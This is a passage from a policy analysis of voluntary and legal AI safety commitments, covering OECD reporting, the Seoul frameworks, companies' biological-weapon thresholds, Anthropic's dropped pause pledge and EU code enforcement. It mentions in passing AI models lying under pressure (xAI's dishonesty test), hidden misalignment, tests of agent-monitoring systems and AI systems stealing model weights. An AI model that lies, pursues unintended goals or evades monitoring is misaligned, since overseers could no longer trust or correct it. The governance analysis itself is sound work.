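The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire in May 2026. The new form separates companies that build models from those that build applications or use them, and it replaces many open questions with boxes to tick. For example, in the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a company can tick "independent third-party red teaming" and then indicate whether a government AI safety institute took part. Researchers can count such answers across companies, which they couldn't easily do with written answers.

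The new form also requires more specific evidence. A company that says it publishes test results must indicate which kinds and link to them. It must also explain at what point it considers a severe risk unreasonable, which the first questionnaire mentioned only as an example. But a company without formal thresholds may describe its decision-making instead, and the OECD has set no threshold of its own.

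Some boxes require very little. Companies asked what programmes they have to encourage people to report risks can select paid rewards for outsiders, but also "internal incentives and culture", which almost any company could tick. A ticked box for outside red-teaming does not show which models the outsiders tested, for how long or what they found.

So the second questionnaire makes it easier to see what companies claim to do, and sometimes to check it. But the revision did not change the code's eleven actions, which still don't specify how much a company has to do to meet them.

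Participation grew, though less than the OECD's announcement suggested. When it launched the new version, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report. By late November it had published 35 reports under the new version, only about 20 from organisations on that list. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI, the leading French developer, had pledged to report but had not. Anthropic reported although it was not on the list.

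It is easy to check whether a company has filed a report, but the pledge to file one had no deadline. The OECD only encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September if they wanted to be in its next analysis, so Amazon can still keep its promise by reporting next year.

At least nine of the 25 organisations from the first round had not reported again. Participants are supposed to report every twelve months, and Amazon's only report was 13 months old. The OECD may remove late organisations from its list of participants, but it doesn't have to.

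Ten of the 35 reports came from France, which had produced none in the first round, according to the list on the OECD website. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and promoted the launch, so recruitment by the host government probably explains much of the growth. Many of the newcomers are small companies that use AI or build applications with it. Their reports widen participation, as the OECD intended, but add little information about the most powerful models. Meta and xAI still had not submitted reports.

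### Pledges in Canada, China and India

Canada published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, a month before the G7 code, and it is more exact in places. Developers of systems for public use promise to have third parties audit those systems before release, although the code doesn't specify what the auditors should examine or require anyone to publish their findings. Developers also promise to publish a description of the types of training data they used and to provide a free method of detecting content that their systems generate. The code gives different duties to companies that develop systems and companies that operate them, a distinction that the OECD added to its questionnaire only in 2026. The Canadian government intended the code to fill the gap until Parliament passed an AI law, but the bill lapsed in January 2025.

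In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments that a national industry alliance had drawn up. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and be more open about their safety measures. These promises closely resemble those that other companies made in Seoul seven months earlier. They describe identifiable actions but set no pass mark for the tests and no deadline for disclosure.

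Companies made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at India's AI summit in February 2026. The first commits them to publishing statistics on how people use their AI, based on anonymised data, to help researchers understand its economic effects. The second commits them to evaluating their models in "a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and working with local organisations on tests for languages that existing tests cover poorly. Outsiders can check whether a company has published any statistics. The second commitment is looser because a company could evaluate its models in only two languages and still satisfy the word "subset".

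| Text | Act | Date | Evidence | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, September 2023 | Outside audit, among others | Before release, for audits | Published description of training data, but no published audit | Similar subjects to the White House commitments |
| G7, October 2023 | Public report on each significant release, among others | None | Report with contents left open | Several passages from the White House commitments |
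| China, December 2024 | Red-teaming and safety teams | None | Disclosure in general terms | Similar promises to those made in Seoul |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Usage statistics and tests in several languages | None | Statistics for the first, none specified for the second | Later used in the OECD questionnaire |

The last case of borrowing is the most promising. The OECD turned the first New Delhi commitment into a question that companies answer with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and asks those that answer "yes" to link to or describe what they publish. A company that made the commitment and did nothing would have to admit it, claim that the question didn't apply, make a false statement or stay out of the framework. The OECD turned the second commitment into a box to tick, with space to specify the tests. The wording of the commitments hasn't changed, but readers can now find out more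 easily whether a company claims to have acted on them.

### How much is self-reporting worth?

The AI reports have an advantage over the self-assessments under Responsible Care because they are public, and anyone who knows of a false answer can say so. Preparing them may also be useful. Several participants told the OECD that the work had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. This is plausible, although these organisations chose to take part and had some reason to justify the effort.

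It is less clear that the reports create pressure from peers or customers, because that depends on whether people can tell good reports from bad ones. Participants strongly objected to any ranking. The OECD says they argued that it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from reporting. The worry is reasonable, because a company that admits to a weak testing programme would look worse than one that describes the same programme vaguely. But if nobody compares the reports, a company with excellent safeguards gets little credit for them. Bogen and colleagues add that companies may resist closer comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices.

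Another hope is that the reports will give lawmakers a template by showing which practices are common enough to require of everyone. Companies' reports under the European disinformation code are a partial precedent. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa call the wider package of G7 principles and policies a promising signal of international alignment. So far, though, law seems to influence the reports more than the reverse. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that companies stressed EU legislation as a source of their approach to AI governance. The OECD's new form also includes the European code of practice for general-purpose AI in its list of documents that companies can say they follow.

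The strongest reason for doubt is that companies lose so little by leaving things out. A company can answer selectively, fail to renew its report or never submit one, and the most it loses is a place on a web page. The OECD's reports also contain few figures, and companies that don't take part provide no data for comparison, so nobody could use the reports for a study like King and Lenox's of the chemical industry.

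Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies could state which parts of their reports an independent auditor has checked, who did it and what they found. They also suggest that governments and large customers could consider the reports when choosing suppliers. Companies that didn't report would then risk losing business, but companies would also have a stronger reason to exaggerate in their reports, so this would work much better if independent audits were in place first.

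## 2024 to 2026: the Seoul commitments and companies' own safety frameworks

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a new set of promises by 16 companies. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The companies promised to publish, by a set date, which risks they considered unreasonable, whereas the G7 code had let developers decide this privately.

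The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Companies also promised to:

- set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable"
- explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds
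- set out what they will do if a model reaches one

The companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard would keep the risks below the thresholds. A note adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Neither the White House commitments nor the G7 code has a comparable requirement. But the note doesn't specify who should be able to assess this, so a threshold that only the company can check might qualify.

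The promise to publish has nearly every element of a testable commitment: named companies, a specific action, a deadline, and evidence anyone can look up. The promise to stop is much harder to test, because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. Companies may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". They can change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly.

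### Who published a framework

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 companies. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, and it gave six of them an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

A company could meet the deadline and still fall short on part of the commitment. Meta was among the ten, although it had published a framework a week before the summit. So was xAI, which released a draft on the day the summit opened and a finished version in August.

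Four more companies joined after Seoul. MLex (2025) reported that the UK government updated the list of signatories three days before the Paris summit, adding Chinese companies such as MiniMax. The table shows the status of all 20 companies in December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
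|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something related | IBM, Samsung |
| Had not published one | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

So ten of the original 16 companies had kept the promise ten months after it was due. The governments had named each company as one that would publish a framework. A company whose models trail the leaders would therefore have a weak excuse for publishing nothing if it argued that the commitments cover only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

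Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so they had to do little to meet this part of the pledge. Seven other original signatories wrote their first frameworks after signing. Some might have done so anyway, but this is still better evidence that a pledge changed what companies did than the scores for the White House commitments, which counted old work along with new.

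### What "publicly report" meant for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of "current best practices", most of them in the words of the White House commitments. One is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses. In 2025 a dispute arose over what this required of Google.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025. Twenty-two days later, it published a model card, a short document about a model's abilities and safety tests. Google explained the gap by saying that the first release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul pledge.

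The critics have a good argument that late reporting undermines the pledge's purpose, because people need to know about a model's dangers when they can start using it. A company can also call almost any release experimental. But the pledge sets no deadline or minimum contents for reports, and Google did publicly report on the model, so it's hard to show that it broke the pledge as written. Adding "on the day of release" would have settled the timing, though people could still have argued about whether the card contained enough.

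### From threshold to decision

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. OpenAI's framework is one example.

OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. In one example, someone with only basic technical training could use a model to make a known biological weapon. The company uses this to set a capability threshold, called "High", at which the model gives such people meaningful help. A second threshold, "Critical", covers worse cases, such as a model that enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat.

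Testers then evaluate the model. They might ask it expert questions or run an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model and others without it. They also have to draw out the model's full ability, or a dangerous model will look safe. A model that fails with a poor prompt may succeed with a better one or with extra tools.

A model that reaches either threshold needs safeguards, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even while OpenAI is still developing it. Some safeguards limit what users can do, for example by blocking dangerous answers, and others protect the model's weights from theft.

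Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the people who decide whether safeguards are good enough all work for the company or sit on its board. The company's leaders can approve or reject recommendations from an internal advisory group, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

Vague wording can enter at any of these steps. Suppose 4 of 40 novices complete a set of laboratory tasks using only the internet, and 10 of 40 complete them using both the internet and the model, a rise in the success rate from 10% to 25%. OpenAI's definition gives no figure for "meaningful" help, so two careful readers could disagree about whether the model in this trial had reached "High".

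### Five companies on biological weapons

Nearly all the frameworks cover biological weapons, so comparing their thresholds for this risk is a fair test of whether companies agree on more than which risks to cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the companies' thresholds. The table gives each company's lowest threshold and uses the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025.

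| Company | Who might misuse the model | What counts as crossing the line | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | It can "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Not stated in the definition |
| OpenAI | "Novice" actors | It gives "meaningful" help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | It adds expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
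| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | They can succeed at complex biological work | What the model would "uniquely enable" |
| xAI | Anyone asking restricted questions | It answers 1 in 20 or more | Not applicable |

The first four companies all worry about people without much expertise, and all ask how much a model would add to what such people could do. But they measure the addition against different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is fixed in 2021, so its threshold doesn't move as other companies' models improve. Under Meta's wording, a model might not meet the threshold if a rival's public model already gave the same help, because Meta's would no longer "uniquely enable" anything.

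The thresholds depend on the words "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", which also have no figures attached. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, and outsiders couldn't say that either company had misapplied its own rule.

xAI is the exception, with a number that anyone can understand. It resembles the invented 500-question pledge with its limit of five harmful answers, although xAI's limit would allow up to 24. But xAI wrote the test with a biosecurity organisation and keeps it internal, so its threshold is precise without being observable. It also measures something else. The other four companies ask what a model is able to do, while xAI asks how often the model answers when it should refuse. A very capable model with good refusal training would pass xAI's test and could still cross the other companies' thresholds.

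Another of xAI's limits is exact but lenient. To be released, a model must have a "dishonesty rate" below 1 in 2 on a public test of whether models lie under pressure, so a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

### What most frameworks have in common

METR looked for nine elements in the 12 published frameworks:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
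| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

These counts show agreement on more specific themes than the early reviews of principles, which counted words like "transparency". But they record only whether a framework includes an element, not whether the wording is firm. For example, Amazon counts as including safeguards because it promises to "apply appropriate safeguards".

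The elements that every company included are among the least burdensome for companies. Fewer companies set conditions for halting development, which could make a developer lose its market position, or committed to testing a model at full strength, which makes the model more likely to cross a threshold.

Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI committed in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds, but METR found no conditions for halting development in any of their frameworks. Leaving out capability thresholds is less clearly a breach, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk.

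### How graders scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues did the most detailed grading, with criteria for how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs the whole process. Their study comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that also publishes ratings of individual companies, so the study and the ratings should count as the work of one grader.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade companies for its AI Safety Index. The panel considers safety frameworks alongside matters such as current harms, governance and information sharing. Both organisations published results in July 2025:

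| Company | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C- |
| xAI | 18% | D |

The graders agree that Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead and that no company was doing well. The Midas Project had also put Anthropic first, with an unimpressive grade. The graders disagree about Meta, which, of these five companies, has the third-highest score from SaferAI but shares the lowest grade from the institute. This is probably because SaferAI scored what companies had written about managing risk, while the institute's panel also considered what they did, and Meta's framework was apparently better than its record.

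All three organisations want companies to do more about AI risk, which may make them stricter than other graders but doesn't explain the order in which they rank companies. More importantly, a framework's score can go out of date at any time, because the company can rewrite the framework.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced that scale with "High" and "Critical" thresholds and added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

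The company said that before doing this it would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

Outsiders can confidently check only the announcement. The condition about overall risk is also easier to meet than it looks, because a second model that helps people make weapons adds less danger than the first. Once another company had released such a model, OpenAI could lower its safeguards and still say that it had hardly changed the total risk. If several companies adopted the clause, the least careful developer would in effect set the limit for all of them.

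Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause and to OpenAI no longer requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. An outsider can no longer tell from the framework which safeguards a "High" model will have, because the answer depends partly on what other companies release. A defender could say that OpenAI was only being open about what any company would do under competitive pressure, and had at least promised to tell people when it did so.

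### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. As quoted by PC Gamer, the original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. This commitment applied regardless of what competitors did, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as covering both development and deployment.

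Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still current in early December, separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry. Most of the stricter demands are among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Some of its commitments apply only if it is confident that competitors are doing the same. It also remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

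Other parts of the policy changed too, some of them earlier:

| Subject | Older wording | Newer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Time between evaluations | 3 months | 6 months (October 2024) |
| Thieves that the security standard known as ASL-3 need not stop | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | All sophisticated or state-compromised insiders (May 2025) |
| Help with new biological weapons | Substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs" | Replacing one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists in a well-funded team (2026) |
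| Automated AI research | Doing all the work of an entry-level researcher | Replacing the entire research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress (2026) |

The newer thresholds are more precise in some ways. According to footnotes on new biological weapons, a well-funded team might have millions of dollars and members with recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the weapon's effects would be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. These details settle many borderline cases that the earlier term "moderately resourced" left open.

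Anthropic also explains what doubling the pace of progress would mean. If developers use 3 times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become 3 times as efficient, the combined effect equals a 9-fold increase in computing power. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Anthropic added a clearer definition after readers pointed out that the February wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier to achieve.

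But a more exact threshold can also be higher. The new wording would trigger extra measures later than the old entry-level threshold, because replacing a whole research staff is much harder than replacing one junior member. Crossing a threshold also leads to less action than before. For AI that could help produce new biological weapons, the recommendations call for security that would stop even well-resourced attackers, while Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and share policy ideas with governments.

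It isn't clear whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments by dropping the pause. In signing them, it promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds, with no exception for competition. But the commitments also describe their numbered paragraphs, including the one about stopping, as "approaches" that may evolve if a company publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did. If that covers dropping the pause, a signatory can withdraw from the firmest promise in the document by explaining why.

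### Were the early thresholds badly drawn?

In its first year under its safety framework, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. It had also promised evaluations with enough safety margin to catch a dangerous ability before a model grew 6 times larger in effective computing power, but its methods couldn't predict this confidently. By February 2026 it had become hard to rule out that a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, and the company wrote that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

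Critics can point to the timing of Anthropic's changes. The company missed a three-month testing interval and then doubled it, saying this would avoid rushed tests. It narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before announcing its first use of the standard. It dropped the promise to pause two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out one of its thresholds. In the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

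The timing of a rule change doesn't establish the company's motive. A company learns that a rule is badly written when it first has to apply it, so honest corrections and convenient ones tend to come at the same time. The three-day delay, for example, did no obvious harm, and people know about it only because Anthropic published it.

However, a badly drawn threshold is a reason to draw a better one, and doesn't explain why Anthropic stopped promising to pause when a model crosses it. Anthropic justifies that change by pointing to competition. It argues in the policy that if one developer stops while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

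This argument is serious, and it was equally so in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company also concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment before it had ever been required to pause, because it expected that keeping the commitment might do more harm than good. Critics say companies loosen exact promises as those promises begin to constrain them. That description therefore fits the change to the pause commitment better than it fits most of the changes to thresholds.

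Any lawmaker who had treated the 2023 policy as evidence that a leading developer would stop on its own would have been mistaken. Anthropic now favours having third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Some laws already require companies to publish frameworks, but most of them still let the company write the thresholds.

### Less binding, easier to see

Anthropic published more even though it promised less. Its new policy requires Risk Reports, which explain why the company believes its models' benefits justify their risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes numbered claims, such as that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely". (Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.) Outside experts can challenge such an argument in detail, but there is no set standard for deciding whether it passes.

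METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed parts of two of Anthropic's reports in 2026. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Since April, a trust that helps choose Anthropic's board has been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of dated goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Some are close to testable. In February 2026 it set a goal of being able, by 1 January 2027, to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The goal specifies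 an action, a threshold and a date, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the rewritten threshold for automated research, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that, according to a document dated the day before, Anthropic's newest released model had not met it. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts progress that the company either observes or expects. Outsiders cannot check what the company expects, so they cannot check the threshold, even with its 81-fold example. In this case, though, counting expected progress led Anthropic to declare the threshold met sooner than current models required.

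At the end of the month, Anthropic did hold models back. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that it postponed a public release because its systems for detecting misuse weren't good enough, and that it had restricted its own employees' use of a frontier model. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues for slowing down.

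The delay is evidence against the prediction that Anthropic would do nothing that interfered with its business unless it had made a binding promise. But it came weeks after elections in which many voters had turned against the AI industry, so the company had other reasons to look careful. Amodei described the missing standard as the one "that we believe more capable models require". Outsiders can therefore check whether Anthropic holds the model back for six weeks, but not whether the model should be released after that.

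## 2024 to 2026: the European code of practice for general-purpose AI

Anthropic was free to drop its promise to pause because no law required it to pause. In the European Union, the law came before the voluntary code. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with broadly worded duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The code followed on 10 July 2025 and set out how a company could meet those duties. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them.

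### The duties and the gap they left

Under European Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, security or society. The Commission is reviewing the higher threshold.

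The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of that part of the Act, lists four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training

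Providers that publish their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out four further duties for providers of models that do: evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

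Much of this is as vague as the voluntary codes. A company can't tell from the Act whether it has three days or three weeks to report an incident, or what "adequate" protection has to stop. Unlike with the voluntary codes, a regulator and ultimately a court can decide these questions.

Lawmakers also provided a way to fill the gap sooner. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must help companies and others draw up codes of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, the AI Office should aim for codes with clear objectives, specific measures and, "as appropriate", performance indicators. The codes had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If none was finished by 2 August, or if the AI Office found the result inadequate, the Commission could write common rules that would bind everyone.

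### What signing gives a company

Companies must meet their legal duties whether or not they sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. A signatory can point to the code when the Commission asks how it complies. A company that doesn't sign has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Its measures may well be adequate, but it has to justify each one without knowing in advance what the Commission will accept.

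The benefit is smaller than some early accounts suggested. Article 53 gives a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company is complying with the law, only to companies that follow harmonised standards. These are formal technical standards that European bodies draw up for use with EU laws. Providers may rely on a code only until such a standard exists. LexisNexis' *EU General-Purpose AI Draft Code* (2024) incorrectly described following a code as giving the same presumption.

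As the law firm Paul Weiss notes, the code's drafters described it as guidance that creates no new legal obligations. A signatory that misses one of the code's deadlines has therefore broken a commitment but not necessarily violated the Act. The Commission would still have to show that the signatory had breached the underlying duty, though the missed deadline would be evidence against the company.

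### Two provisions on the way to the final text

Independent experts wrote the code in consultation with nearly 1,000 companies, campaign groups, academics and others. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and missed the May deadline by about ten weeks. Two provisions changed in ways that affect whether anyone can check compliance with them.

Under the November 2024 draft, companies with the riskiest models would enable independent experts to assess the risks and safeguards, though much depended on what was considered appropriate. By March 2025, this had become a commitment to obtain an independent assessment before putting a model on the market, with exceptions. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include large American technology companies, complained that such assessments were burdensome.

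The final text narrows the commitment. Outsiders must evaluate the model, whereas the March draft had them assess systemic risk more broadly. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. The text gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search.

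That example makes the second exception much easier to test. Without it, a company could email two busy laboratories, wait a weekend, and report that it had found no one. The first exception is looser, because the company initially judges whether two models are similar enough. On balance, the provision became more testable between November and July, since a duty to get something done at a known stage replaced "enable". Industry pressure is a plausible reason for the narrower scope, but the fact that the change followed complaints doesn't prove it.

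The other provision concerns piracy. Developers collect training data with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, and some of those pages contain pirated books and films. The November draft called for reasonable measures to keep crawlers away from piracy sites, with a Commission watch list as a guide. The March draft referred to "reasonable efforts". Groups representing authors, publishers and performers attacked that draft as too weak, and the final text omits the qualifier. Signatories promise to exclude websites that courts or public authorities in Europe have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale.

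| | November 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluation** | | |
| Verb | Enable | Ensure |
| Exceptions | Left to judgement | A similar model already assessed, or no evaluator found |
| Evidence | Left open | A report to the AI Office |
| **Piracy sites** | | |
| Verb | Take reasonable measures to exclude | Exclude |
| Threshold | A watch list, as a guide | A finding by a court or public authority |
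| Evidence | Left open | Left open |

The rule on piracy sites became much more exact but also narrower, since a site widely known to host pirated films doesn't count until an authority has ruled on it. Breaches are about as hard to detect as before, because the people best placed to notice them are the operators of the piracy sites, who can see crawlers in their server logs but are unlikely to report them to EU regulators.

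### The three chapters

Every signatory can use the chapters on transparency and copyright. The longer Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk. It requires the kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul, and a report on each model before release. The table lists sample measures, from easiest to hardest to check.

| Measure | What the code fixes | Who could check it |
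|---|---|---|
| Contact details for requests about the model | The company publishes them on its website or by similar means | Anyone |
| Information for companies building on a model | Within 14 days of a request, save in exceptional circumstances | The company that asked |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office |
| Safety framework | A copy to the AI Office within 5 business days of its completion | The AI Office |
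| Preventing outputs that infringe copyright | "Appropriate and proportionate" safeguards | The AI Office, with difficulty |
| Keeping risk acceptable | The company writes its own criteria | The AI Office, against those criteria only |

The incident deadlines are the best example of the code making vague law exact. The code replaces "without undue delay" with a deadline of two days when a model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as lasting injury. Anyone who knows when the company learned of the incident and when its report arrived can check whether it met the deadline.

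The provision on acceptable risk is the hardest to check, and most of the safety chapter depends on it. Signatories promise not to release a model unless its systemic risks are acceptable. They must define measurable risk levels and leave a safety margin, but they choose where to set the levels. As with the companies' own frameworks, two developers could follow the code faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

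The public sees little of this. Companies send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only as far as that helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. For most of the safety measures, the European code therefore lets one regulator check what companies do, where previously nobody outside them could. That is a large improvement on the White House commitments, but its value depends on whether the regulator checks.

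### Who signed, and who did not

The Commission lists 21 full signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, half of the 16 companies that first signed the Seoul commitments. Most of the others are smaller European developers, such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. Google signed but warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe.

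Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The first complaint is odd, because the code's main benefit is to reduce uncertainty. The second has some merit. The Act requires companies to evaluate their models, and its preamble mentions both internal and independent testing, but the code normally requires independent testing. To make a broad duty exact, a code has to choose one interpretation of it, and a company that prefers an interpretation that costs less to follow will see that choice as an extra demand.

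Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions were an overreach. It still has to meet the transparency and copyright duties, and the Commission notes that it must show its compliance by other means.

In this case, at least, xAI turned down the part of the code where outsiders had the most money at stake. The copyright chapter affects the supply of training data, over which many developers were facing lawsuits. Companies might have been expected to resist the safety chapter most, since it is by far the longest of the three, but xAI had already committed itself to much of its subject matter in Seoul, and the chapter lets a company decide what counts as acceptable risk.

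### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the AI Office could talk to companies but not penalise them. Its powers have been much stronger since 2 August 2026. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission can demand documents, test a model or have others test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with sales above €500 million.

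A false answer can itself lead to a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must name the penalties for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Under the G7 code's reporting scheme, the most a company could lose for a false answer is its place on a list.

The Commission can also choose who examines a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules, in force since 10 August, on how companies must grant access and how the Commission appoints independent experts. Under the code, however, the developer selects the outside evaluators. Access used to depend on companies' goodwill and could be slow. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

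The AI Office still prefers dialogue to formal enforcement. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls technical dialogues with companies "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where they aren't enough.

It used the first of those powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, so the account is close to first-hand. Two days later the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, explained the requests in an interview with Euractiv, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models were also asked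 about security, including how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model and how much access they give outside evaluators.

The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Many developers had published only sparse summaries, or none. The Commission therefore began with the duty that is easiest to check, because the AI Office had issued a template for the summary and anyone can see whether a company has filled it in.

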